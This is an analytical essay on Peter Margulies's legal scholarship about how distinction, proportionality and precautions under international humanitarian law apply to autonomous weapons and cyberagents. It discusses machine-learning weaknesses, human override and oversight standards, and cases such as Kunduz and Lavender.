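# Peter Margulies on distinction, proportionality and precautions for military AI

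## The rules of attack and the weaknesses Margulies sees in AI

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or *jus in bello*, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Many of its rules on attack appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty whose drafters did not have machine learning in mind. Peter Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, writes about how those rules apply to weapons and software that act without a human decision at each step. He holds that existing law can govern such systems, provided states accept demanding duties of care when they design and use them.

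Margulies writes about two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. An autonomous cyberagent, his term, is software that chooses and carries out actions on computer networks without specific prior human approval. His fullest argument concerns cyberagents, and a reason that holds for software defending a network may not hold for an armed drone.

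Margulies has been a professor of law at Roger Williams since July 2001, according to the curriculum vitae published by Roger Williams University School of Law (2021). He teaches national security law, immigration law and professional responsibility, and most of his publications concern surveillance, immigration and terrorism. His main writings on military autonomy are few:

- "Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable" (2017), on the responsibility of commanders for computer-guided lethal force, is a chapter in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*, which Jens David Ohlin edited.
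- "The Other Side of Autonomous Weapons" (2019), on using AI to improve compliance with IHL, is a chapter in the collection by Alcala and Jensen (2019), *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict*.
- The longest treatment of cyber operations is Margulies (2020), *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, an article in the journal International Law Studies. His university lists it under the title of an earlier draft, *Autonomous Weapons in the Cyber Domain* (2020).
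- "A Moment in Time" (2021) is a shorter version of that article, in the volume that Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) edited, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*.

The 2021 chapter cuts his discussion of AI's flaws to a single paragraph, so the account of them below follows the 2020 article.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction, in Articles 48 and 51 of the Protocol, allows a party to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It also bans indiscriminate attacks. Proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. Article 57(1) also imposes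 a continuing duty of "constant care" to spare civilians.

A hypothetical airstrike shows how the rules work together. An air force has reports that the opposing army keeps artillery shells in a warehouse at the edge of a town. The bakery next door has ten workers, who arrive at four in the morning.

Under the first rule, distinction, the warehouse is a military objective if it holds shells. But if the army emptied it last week and a trader now stores flour there, it is a civilian object and the air force may not attack it. The air force may not target the bakery in either case.

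If the shells are there, the commander must weigh the likely harm to the bakery and its workers against the value of destroying the shells. Destroying a depot that supplies a battery shelling the front might justify some risk to the workers, but destroying a few crates of old ammunition would not. The comparison depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so an unforeseeable death does not by itself make the strike unlawful, and a reckless strike is not excused because the workers happened to escape harm.

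The duty to take precautions can require more than proportionality does. A strike at five in the morning might pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful if the air force could have struck at two, when the bakery was empty, without losing any military advantage. The air force might also have to send a drone to confirm that the shells are still there, or choose a smaller bomb.

The extent of this duty depends on what counts as "feasible". Margulies explains that a step is feasible if it is practicable given the attacker's resources, the available technology and tactical needs, such as saving a scarce weapon for a later battle or keeping a new capability secret. If the air force has one drone and needs it elsewhere, the law does not oblige it to watch the warehouse for a week, even though it could. But Margulies warns that a definition of feasibility that imposed no duties would make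 the rule meaningless. He expects the duty to grow as a technology becomes cheaper and more widespread, because cost and secrecy become weaker excuses for not using it.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so the articles do not bind it as treaty law. It is still bound by customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as legally binding. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions as customary rules, but it does not accept every clause of the Protocol as custom, so the details of Article 57 are open to argument.

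### What machine learning does badly

In machine learning, a developer gives a program a large set of examples, the training set, and the program derives patterns from them. The developer then tries the program on a separate test set and reviews its performance after some time in use. Such a program might classify the warehouse from aerial images or estimate how many people are in the bakery. Margulies grants that these systems can draw inferences in moments from data that would take people months to work through, and can find patterns that people miss. He also says that they do not feel the anger or fear that distorts human judgment. He is concerned about four weaknesses, one of them in the people who check the machine.

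Margulies calls the first weakness brittleness, meaning that a small change in the input can produce a large and apparently arbitrary change in the output. In one experiment he cites, computer scientists added a few white specks to a photograph of a stop sign, and a neural network (a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units) classified it as a yield sign. In other experiments, turning an image on its side or upside down made a network much worse at identifying an object it had previously recognised. A child can still recognise an upside-down lion by its mane and teeth, but a network has only the context its training data supplied. Its developers may not notice what they left out, because much of their own understanding of a scene is automatic.

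These examples describe image classifiers of the late 2010s, and Margulies says that his sketch of facial recognition is not meant to be up to date. A doctored stop sign from that period is poor evidence of how often a system in 2026 would misidentify a warehouse. To estimate that rate, a military would need to test the particular system under the conditions in which it will work, including smoke, damaged buildings and an enemy trying to fool it.

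His other main example is less dated. Developers trained a model to rank pneumonia patients by how urgently they needed treatment. The model rated patients who also had asthma as low risk, although the combination is dangerous. Doctors knew of the danger and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment gave them better outcomes. From the record of those outcomes, the model learned to associate asthma with low risk. A hospital that relied on the ranking would have treated some of its most endangered patients last.

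Researchers found the mistake only by comparing the model's outputs with the inputs. They could then supply more data to correct it. Margulies thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict all such gaps.

Margulies discusses the case under brittleness, but it is a different fault. Nobody altered the input, and the records could all have been accurate. The model's forecast was even right in a sense, because asthmatic patients did do well as long as doctors kept rushing them to intensive care. The forecast becomes a problem when someone uses it to decide who needs that care. Better image recognition would not fix this.

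Margulies does not apply the hospital example to targeting, but it is relevant there too. Suppose an air force trains a model on its past strikes to estimate civilian casualties. Its planners have always taken special care near schools, striking at night with small bombs, so the records show few casualties there. The model may then associate a nearby school with low civilian harm. A planner who trusts the estimate could approve a large bomb at midday. The planner would use the low figure as the expected harm in the proportionality assessment, and the precautions that had produced it would seem unnecessary.

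The next weakness is biased data. People choose and label the examples, and the labels can reflect their prejudices about race, religion or nationality. Unlabeled data can be biased too, because people still decide which data to supply and in what proportions. A model can also draw a bad inference from the data it has. Margulies imagines a system for detecting terrorists that relies on facial hair, since some terrorists who profess Islam wear beards. It would miss white nationalists and flag many innocent men, because hardly any bearded Muslim men are terrorists. He also worries that software trained mostly on analyses blaming Iran for cyber intrusions may wrongly attribute one to Iran when the intruder was Russia, China or a criminal gang, leading to a response against the wrong party.

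Even a good model can flag more civilians than fighters when fighters are rare. In a town of 100,000 people, 100 of them fighters, a model that flags 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would flag 95 fighters and 999 civilians. Its developer could truthfully claim that it classifies about 99 percent of the town correctly, yet only about 9 percent of the people it flags would be fighters. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises in any search for a few fighters among many civilians. An attacker who treated the flag as sufficient identification would mostly be attacking civilians.

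Margulies's third concern is that outputs can be hard to explain. Some models are easy to follow. In a decision tree, for example, a reviewer can trace through the branches which factor led to which result. Neural networks are generally more accurate, but they combine so many variables that the reason for a given answer can't be put in an ordinary sentence. A commander who receives the output "ammunition store, high confidence" may be unable to tell whether it was based on the trucks outside the warehouse or the colour of its roof. Developers can change one input at a time and see whether the answer changes. Margulies considers such methods useful but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

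All this makes the people who check the machine more important, but Margulies warns that they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People who work alongside an automated system grow complacent and become slower to notice its mistakes. A doctor reviewing a computer's reading of a scan, for example, may give it only a cursory look, believing that the computer is almost always right. Margulies also cites the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which software acting on a single sensor overstated the risk of a stall and pushed the aircraft's nose down. This is a weaker example of automation bias, because the pilots struggled to regain control of the aircraft, and he notes evidence that the designers had paid too little attention to human habits and response times, which is a failure of design as much as of excessive trust.

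The scan is the more troubling case for military use because it suggests that better models could make human checking worse. An officer who has seen a system identify 500 targets correctly has little reason to check the next one carefully. Requiring an officer to approve every strike then offers less protection than it appears to, unless the officer also has the time and information to disagree.

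### Duties of care instead of a broad ban

Some critics conclude from this unreliability that autonomous weapons would violate the principle of distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that these critics misunderstand the principle and overlook how militaries are developing and deploying the weapons. Margulies, however, accepts that leaving targeting decisions to computers, with little or no human ability to veto them in real time, could produce substantial violations. He wants the law to address this danger through duties of care. These include dynamic diligence, his standard of continuing and adjustable human responsibility for an autonomous weapon, and four kinds of precaution before and after the use of cyberagents. The law of armed conflict already includes a general duty to take feasible precautions,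 but he says much of the specific content he gives that duty for cyberagents is *lex ferenda*, the law as he thinks it should be.

In the 2020 article, Margulies rejects a broad prohibition because of how it would affect cyber operations. A network intrusion can do its damage in seconds, before any human could approve a response. He argues that if the law placed onerous limits on automated responses, a state that illegally struck first would keep the advantage it had gained. He predicts that states will reject any legal duty with this result.

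The argument is strongest where there is a clear wrongdoer and no time to deliberate. It fits the law on self-defence and on countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that a wronged state takes to make another state comply with its obligations. Margulies extends it to the conduct of armed conflict, where it is weaker. IHL binds both sides equally, whoever started the war, so a permission that helps the victim respond also helps the aggressor attack. Speed also matters less in many physical attacks. The planners of the warehouse strike have hours or days, so waiting for a human decision does them little harm. His reasoning applies much better to a ship's crew facing incoming missiles, who may have only seconds.

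## Distinction and when a human must be able to intervene

Margulies describes two ways an autonomous weapon could breach the rule of distinction. It could learn from its data that it is allowed to attack civilians, or it could wrongly infer that a particular civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they do so, for example by firing at soldiers.

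A weapon could learn to attack civilians without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains a model on records of past strikes in which the air force listed everyone it killed as a fighter. If some of the dead were farmers walking along a road at dawn, the model may treat that as a sign of a fighter. A test set from the same records would not expose the mistake, because the model's answers would match the false labels.

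Wrong inferences about participation are harder to rule out, because both the evidence and the law can be unclear. A man carrying a long tube across a field may have a rocket launcher or an irrigation pipe. Even if a camera could distinguish the two, lawyers disagree about which kinds of help to an armed group count as direct participation. A developer who labels images of people carrying supplies has to take a side in that dispute.

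A bad proxy, such as the facial hair in Margulies's example about detecting terrorists, would add to these mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical region has 100,000 men, 500 of them fighters. If 95 percent of the fighters and 60 percent of the other men wear beards, a model that relies on beards will flag 475 fighters and 59,700 civilians. A much better model that flagged the same 475 fighters but only 5 percent of the civilians would still flag 4,975 civilians.

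With these invented numbers, running a second model on the flagged men would leave about 451 fighters and 249 civilians flagged, if it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated. If both models relied on the same proxy, the second would clear hardly anyone. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A flag from either model could justify looking at someone more closely, but not attacking them.

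The danger depends heavily on where a military uses the weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that the principle limits when, where and how militaries may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The US Navy has long had fixed autonomous weapons that shoot down missiles approaching its ships, and Margulies thinks these raise less concern than mobile, offensive systems.

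A weapon used for defense can still be unsafe, though. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. People made that decision, but an autonomous system could make the same mistake wherever civilian aircraft fly.

Margulies is less worried about cyber operations because they do not target people directly, but he acknowledges that they can still injure people, for example by disabling a hospital or a city's traffic signals.

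### Dynamic diligence

Margulies proposed the standard of dynamic diligence for physical weapons in his 2017 chapter on commanders' responsibility. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that the standard divides control between people and the machine according to the risk. The weapon must be able to request human review before it attacks in a riskier setting, such as a city with civilians. People must also be able to override it at any time, but they need not approve each attack if the machine does the job at least as well as they would.

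For example, an armed drone that hunts tanks may attack one by itself over empty desert, while an officer watches and can call it off. If its target drives into a village, the drone must hold its fire and alert the officer, who looks at the video, sees a market beside the tank and refuses permission.

Margulies gives two reasons for not requiring human approval every time. Waiting for a person may not be feasible when the weapon has to react quickly, and IHL requires only feasible precautions. Human approval may also fail to protect civilians, because anger, fear and errors of reasoning affect the person giving it. According to Hua, Margulies regards it as an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or puts them at greater risk.

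The request for review depends on the drone recognising that it is over a village, and a brittle model may fail to do so in smoke or among ruined buildings. It would then attack without review in the kind of place where the officer's judgment matters most. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes that commanders mark out areas of the battlefield by risk, for a limited time, and tie the weapon's permitted autonomy to those areas. Combined with dynamic diligence, this would require the drone to request review inside the marked area whether or not it recognised the danger. The map could still be out of date, for instance if refugees had camped in the desert overnight.

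An override also requires a working communications link and an officer with enough time and attention to intervene. The Lieber Institute's post argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three assumptions. If jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can override it, so a drone that keeps attacking no longer meets Margulies's standard. A military could program the drone to stop when it loses contact, but the enemy could then disable it with a jammer.

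Margulies first framed dynamic diligence as a form of command responsibility in which the weapon takes the place of a subordinate. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains that this doctrine makes superiors liable only if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch expects commanders to escape liability for autonomous weapons in most cases. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the technical knowledge to foresee what these systems will do, which makes it hard to show that they should have known.

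Dynamic diligence would help with the problem of foresight. A commander who sent the drone into a city without a working override would have neglected an identifiable duty, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. The standard helps less with the problem that a weapon cannot form a criminal intention or be punished. It therefore works better as a duty of care in using the weapon than as a way to convict a commander of the weapon's "crime". Hua uses it in the first sense, to ask how much human intervention the duty of constant care requires.

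### Approval of every attack, or none

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes would require more human control than Margulies would. In a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which Hua summarises, they proposed requiring a person to make a legal judgment about each attack. A weapon could not move from one attack to the next by itself. Roff and Moyes worry that people who decide only the general plan will know too little about the time and place of each strike to predict its outcome.

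In a city, their proposal and dynamic diligence are similar, because Margulies also wants human review there. The two differ more where the fighting is fast and civilians are few, as in missile defence at sea, because Margulies can argue that a precaution is not feasible if nobody has time to take it.

That answer doesn't cover a slower attack in changing conditions. An officer may release the drone over empty ground at noon, and a column of refugees may arrive by three o'clock. Roff and Moyes would have someone look again before each strike. Under dynamic diligence, the refugees' safety could depend on the drone detecting them or on the officer happening to check.

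Hua has the opposite objection. She thinks a permanent override could itself cause deaths. She points to DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and discovered moves that human players had overlooked. A future weapon might similarly find an attack that looks wrong to its supervisor but harms fewer civilians.

In Hua's example, a weapon is about to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. The supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, which seems more clearly lawful because it resembles a familiar situation. In the printed article, Y would kill fewer than ten civilians, but then the override would save lives. Her argument works only if Y would kill more than ten. If Y would kill fifteen, for example, the override would cause five more deaths. Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would then require the military to insulate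 the weapon from human control.

One bad override does not justify removing the option, since others may prevent a disaster. Suppose that each mistaken override leads to five deaths and each correct one saves twenty people. Out of 100 overrides, 30 correct ones would save 600 people, while the 70 mistakes would lead to 350 deaths. If only ten were correct, they would save 200 people, while the 90 mistakes would lead to 450 deaths. With these invented figures, the override saves lives overall if more than 20 of the 100 are correct. Real rates would differ between weapons, and evidence of this kind is needed to answer Margulies's empirical question.

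Margulies could also keep the override but narrow it. A supervisor who can cancel the strike on X but can't redirect it to Y cannot cause the fifteen deaths there. Cancelling could also lead to deaths if X is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. Still, this design would prevent the harm in Hua's example while letting people stop the weapon.

The comparison with Go is also weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero could learn from the result of every game and the rules never changed. A weapon's developers would often have no reliable count of the civilians it had killed, either to train it with or to confirm that its surprising choice was the better one.

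In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller argues that people may not combine so much authority and capability in a weapon that they cannot reasonably predict whether they can use it lawfully. Hua reads this test as requiring no further human involvement before the weapon attacks if people can make that prediction.

Margulies's example is a crewless submarine that hunts enemy submarines. It would compare signals, sounds and movements with those of sea life and friendly vessels, then calculate the probability that it had found an enemy. It would attack if that probability exceeded a threshold people had set. Fixed rules could still forbid the attack, for example if the enemy was in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel.

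Submarines are a difficult case for dynamic diligence. A submarine that has to stay in contact with a supervisor is easier to detect, so requiring an override at any time would remove much of its military value. Few civilians travel at that depth, so the override would also protect fewer people than it would on land. Margulies's view of fixed naval defences suggests he could make an exception, but he would then have to drop the words "at any time" from his requirement.

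He has a better reply on land. Schuller accepts that distinguishing fighters from civilians is much harder in a crowded city, and he wrote in 2019 that the technology of the time seemed unsuited to it. Testing also leaves some doubt. A system that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That rate would wrongly flag about 995 of the 99,500 civilian men in the earlier example. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield, and an enemy will try to make sure they don't. An override gives people a chance to respond to mistakes that the tests missed.

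### The choice not to shoot

Hua and Schuller both judge a weapon by how well it would comply with IHL. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to fully autonomous weapons even if they comply better than people do. IHL permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the man now looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

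Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon would remove this possibility. It could attack every lawful target it found, so the fighting might become more destructive without becoming less lawful. They also think it matters that people facing such a weapon lose the hope that someone may decide to spare them.

Margulies can accept much of this and keep his standard. Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, and his override provides that ability. In practice, though, the override may rarely lead to mercy. An officer supervising twenty drones is unlikely to notice one man's trousers, and a drone over open ground does not have to prompt her to look.

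The argument about hope also applies to many ordinary weapons. A soldier under artillery fire from 20 kilometres away has little reason to expect that the gunners will see him and stop firing. Shany and Shereshevsky also acknowledge that the human discretion that saved Orwell's enemy comes with the anger and cruelty that lead other soldiers to kill unlawfully.

Shany and Shereshevsky do not treat their objection as absolute. It might no longer hold if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and it would weaken if developers could build weapons that showed restraint. They still disagree with Margulies about how well the machine must perform. He would let it carry out attacks without a person approving each one if it did as well as a human. Shany and Shereshevsky think that matching human performance would not justify giving up human control.

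### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The value of human review depends partly on how strong automation bias is. Shany and Shereshevsky say that researchers have not thoroughly studied how much people defer to military AI, and the experiments they cite have mixed results.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tended to trust highly trained people more than highly trained AI, but they trusted less-trained AI more than less-trained people. Participants more familiar with AI were more likely to rely on it. In an earlier experiment, Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that national security experts were less willing to start military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when human analysts had.

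So people do not automatically accept what a machine recommends. But a survey of the public is a poor guide to how an officer will behave when approving the hundredth target of a shift, and people who are reluctant to rely on AI are not necessarily good at finding its mistakes. An officer who rejected half of all recommendations at random would show little deference but would miss half the errors and discard half the correct identifications. To test Margulies's claim, researchers would need cases with known answers, so that they could compare how many civilians would be attacked if the machine acted alone and if a person reviewed its recommendations.

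The best-known dispute about such review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also reported that the army knew about one in ten of these identifications was wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

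The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Shany and Shereshevsky caution against attributing Gaza's high civilian death toll to AI alone. They suggest that fast or inaccurate targeting systems may have contributed, but so may vengeance, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of militants among civilians.

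In both accounts, people decided whether to attack, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But if the report is accurate, human approval of each target gave civilians little protection, which would support Margulies's view that human input is not automatically a precaution. It would also be a problem for dynamic diligence, because an officer could spend the same 20 seconds reviewing a request from a drone over a city.

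### The UN talks after the 2026 Review Conference

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. At the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, its 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Most states favoured a binding agreement, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but the United States and Russia were reluctant.

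The conference instead told states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Any of the 128 states can therefore block a binding text there. States that want one could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined that treaty.

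## Proportionality and the duty to take precautions

Without a new treaty, the existing rules on attack still govern these weapons. Margulies links two of these rules, arguing that a state must take feasible precautions wherever it must act proportionately.

### Avoidable harm and excessive harm

Margulies's main illustration is a cyber operation outside armed conflict. A state takes a countermeasure that benefits it but inconveniences civilians. A feasible technical step would halve the inconvenience without reducing the benefit. If the state goes ahead without that step, Margulies thinks it reasonable to call the avoidable half of the inconvenience "excessive".

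The same reasoning applies to the strike on the warehouse beside the bakery, where the harm is death rather than inconvenience. Suppose a large bomb and a smaller one are equally sure to destroy the shells in the warehouse, but the large one would probably kill four bakery workers and the smaller one two. The air force has plenty of both. If the shells matter so much to the battle that a reasonable commander would not consider four deaths excessive, the large bomb passes the proportionality test. Using it still breaches the rule on precautions, because Article 57 requires attackers to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm where feasible.

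Margulies's wording obscures this result. Four deaths were permissible given the expected military advantage. Two of them are "excessive" only in comparison with the smaller bomb, and that comparison is part of the precautions rule. Merging the tests could also lead a commander to approve an unlawful strike. If the warehouse holds only a few crates of old ammunition, even two deaths may be too many, and choosing the smaller bomb would not make the strike lawful.

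Criminal liability is another reason to keep the tests apart. Margulies (2016), in *Centcom Report on the Kunduz Hospital Attack*, a post on the website Lawfare, points out that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court does not address failures to take precautions. The statute does make it a crime to attack knowing that civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". If all avoidable harm counted as excessive, a commander who knowingly chose the larger bomb might face prosecution for a failure to take precautions, which the statute does not cover.

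Margulies probably does not intend this. Elsewhere in the 2020 article he describes precautions as additional duties that apply even when a state has satisfied proportionality, and the 2016 post makes the same point. The merged wording is useful to him in the law on countermeasures, where he has to derive the duty to take precautions from proportionality because no treaty article expressly requires them, whereas an air force at war is already under an express rule to take them.

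His argument also depends on the two options having equal benefits, so it is strongest where a precaution requires giving up almost nothing. If the smaller bomb had an 80 percent chance of destroying the shells and the larger one 95 percent, the air force would have to accept a lower chance of success to save two lives. Halving the harm would not settle whether it must do so.

### A duty that grows as technology spreads

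Margulies expects more precautions to become that easy to take. An air force with 500 surveillance drones will struggle to explain why it didn't use one to check the bakery, and it has little reason to hide a sensor that every other army has. Margulies cites nuclear weapons as a closely held technology that spread, but small drones would be a better example, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eight decades.

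On this view, Article 57 requires more of attackers as they gain new ways to avoid civilian deaths, even though its text stays the same. A strike that was lawful ten years ago could be unlawful today, even with the same bomb and the same expected deaths, because the attacker now has a way to avoid some of them. A rich state may also have to do more to protect civilians than a poor one fighting in the same town.

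An air force might try to escape the duty by not buying the drones. In discussing countermeasures, Margulies argues that states must deploy more precise technology when they feasibly can. But Article 57 addresses the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they can use only what they have. The article more readily supports a duty to use the drones an air force owns than a duty to buy them.

Precautions can also become less feasible during a war. Margulies says that resource constraints and tactical concerns recede over time, but this is truer of peacetime purchasing than of a long war. By the third year, an air force may have used up its guided bombs, and enemy jammers may have grounded its drones.

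### AI that warns of civilians

AI could become one of these required precautions. Margulies discussed this use of AI in his 2019 chapter, "The Other Side of Autonomous Weapons", and again in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023), which mentions two ways that technology could make attackers more aware of civilians. AI could give planners more information about civilian "patterns of life", a use he takes from a report by CNA, an American research organisation. Technology could also flag unexpected civilians at the target.

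Planners of the warehouse strike might use a program to analyze weeks of video, learn that ten people arrive at the bakery next door at four every morning, and schedule the strike for two. On the night, another program might detect a delivery van outside the bakery and alert the crew.

Neither program selects a target, so the worst a false alarm usually does is delay the strike. A missed van is more dangerous, because the crew may take the absence of an alert as proof that nobody is there. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that AI makes targeting errors harder to detect, and that users are especially likely to defer to outputs presented with high confidence. A screen showing an empty street could lead the crew to defer in the same way. The program would reduce civilian harm only if the crew kept looking for people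 the program had missed.

People can also disregard a correct warning. Margulies's 2023 article discusses confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military had believed he was loading explosives into his car, but he was loading water jugs. According to an article on AI targeting in Just Security, the Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias. A warning about children near the car would have helped only if someone already convinced that the car held a bomb had treated the warning as a reason to stop.

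An attacker has a duty to verify targets even when software searches for them. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* applies that duty to US use of the Maven Smart System, which highlights areas of interest in satellite and surveillance data for analysts. After the system highlights a building, someone still has to find out whether it is a school.

Militaries are also bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how much of this work a machine may do. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He thinks autonomous systems may one day do it as well as people or better. The International Committee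 of the Red Cross, whose position Jensen quotes, holds that the people who plan and carry out attacks must make these judgments, and that AI systems must enable them to do so.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that military AI will make the law of targeting, including proportionality, more mechanical and objective. That is plausible for the estimate of harm. If a military can get a reliable count, it can compare a forecast of four deaths with the actual number. It has no comparable record of how many deaths a given ammunition store is worth, so it can't test a model's assessment that four is "excessive" in the same way. The two uses Margulies mentions are safer because they supply facts for a human decision.

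### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 patients and staff, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016). Margulies's 2016 post describes how one precaution after another failed, though it does not discuss AI.

The gunship took off early because of a report that US troops were under attack. Nobody had time to load its computers with the no-strike list, which gave the hospital's coordinates. The plane's satellite data link then failed, so the crew never received the copy that ground staff emailed.

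Special forces on the ground wanted to hit a prison that the Taliban had taken over. They told the crew to look for an arch-shaped gate, and the crew matched this description to the hospital. The crew watched the building for an hour and asked several times whether the target was large and T-shaped. The special forces confirmed that it was, though they couldn't see which building the crew meant. Even after the hospital's representatives had pleaded with US commanders to stop the attack, the crew reported that they had not touched the hospital, because they still believed it was a different building.

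A proportionality assessment could not reveal this mistake, because it starts from what the attacker expects. Someone who believes that a hospital is a Taliban-held prison expects few civilian deaths there. The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to check that belief, and there was an easy way to do so. The radio still worked, and Margulies notes that ground staff could have passed on the hospital's location by voice if they had found out that the email had not arrived. Common Dreams' *One Year After Kunduz* (2016), written from the hospital's side, adds that the troops wrongly assumed all civilians had fled the city and made no effort to find out.

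Better image recognition on the gunship might not have helped much, because the hospital bore the organisation's own emblems but no red cross or red crescent. The crew also lacked the list that would have identified the hospital. A simple warning that the list was missing, which would not have required machine learning, might have helped more.

The US military accepted that its forces had violated the law of armed conflict, as Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)* emphasises. But it concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, because the harm was unintentional. Margulies reached the same conclusion but rejected that reason, arguing that knowledge is often enough for a war crime and that recklessness may be. He thought the difficulty was that different people each had part of the information and nobody was aware of the full risk. He also thought that a wholesale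 failure to take even rudimentary precautions might violate customary law. Kunduz therefore shows a limit of the duty to take precautions, on which he relies, since an armed force can breach it badly without any individual being guilty of a crime.

### Precautions for cyberagents

Margulies proposes that precautions for autonomous cyberagents begin long before an attack and continue after it. He wants states to review how an agent has performed, carry out reconnaissance, coordinate several methods and repair the damage they cause.

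Reconnaissance means mapping an adversary's network in advance, since there may be no time once an attack begins. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concluded that the law does not prohibit espionage as such. Margulies goes further and argues that a state that wants to use a cyberagent must spy if doing so is feasible and would make the agent more accurate.

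In Margulies's example, Arcadia hides malware in the government networks of Pacifica. The malware analyzes how those networks operate and, when Pacifica attacks, launches a response of similar scale. Without it, Arcadia might have blamed a third country, Ruritania. If Pacifica finds and removes the malware, Arcadia must plant a newer version if it can. Margulies would even require Arcadia to send a person into Pacifica with a thumb drive if no other way in were feasible. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether that would violate Pacifica's sovereignty, but Margulies considers it lawful.

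He defends espionage as an international public good, because states that know more about each other can respond more accurately. But he limits this defence to spying that only copies data. Arcadia's malware can also attack, so Pacifica's engineers would have good reason to treat it as a weapon. Pacifica would have the same duty to plant malware in Arcadia, and each country would then have attack software inside the other's government. A false alarm in either program could start the exchange that the reconnaissance was meant to limit.

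A second part of the proposal is easier to accept. Margulies would treat a state's decision to use an agent as evidence of a proportionality violation if reconnaissance is not feasible and the state can't be reasonably certain that the agent will avoid excessive harm. The same reasoning would count against sending an armed drone into a town that nobody had observed.

Coordination means relying on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, sometimes with one system watching another. Margulies uses the Boeing 737 Max, whose software pushed the nose down based on a single sensor, to show what can go wrong without it. He argues that additional sensors would have shown that the danger of a stall was doubtful. Two conflicting sensors would not have shown which one was wrong, but the software could have refrained from pushing the nose down. Not acting on conflicting readings works when inaction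 is safe. A drone over a village can usually hold its fire, but a cyberagent defending a power grid may allow serious damage if it waits.

Margulies also argues that two or more methods are far harder to fool than one. He imagines that Pacifica alters unused parts of its code so that Arcadia's agent mistakes a government network for a civilian one. He notes that this trick might itself violate a defender's duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. The trick might fool a single method, but he expects a combination to do much better, particularly if one method checks for signs of tampering.

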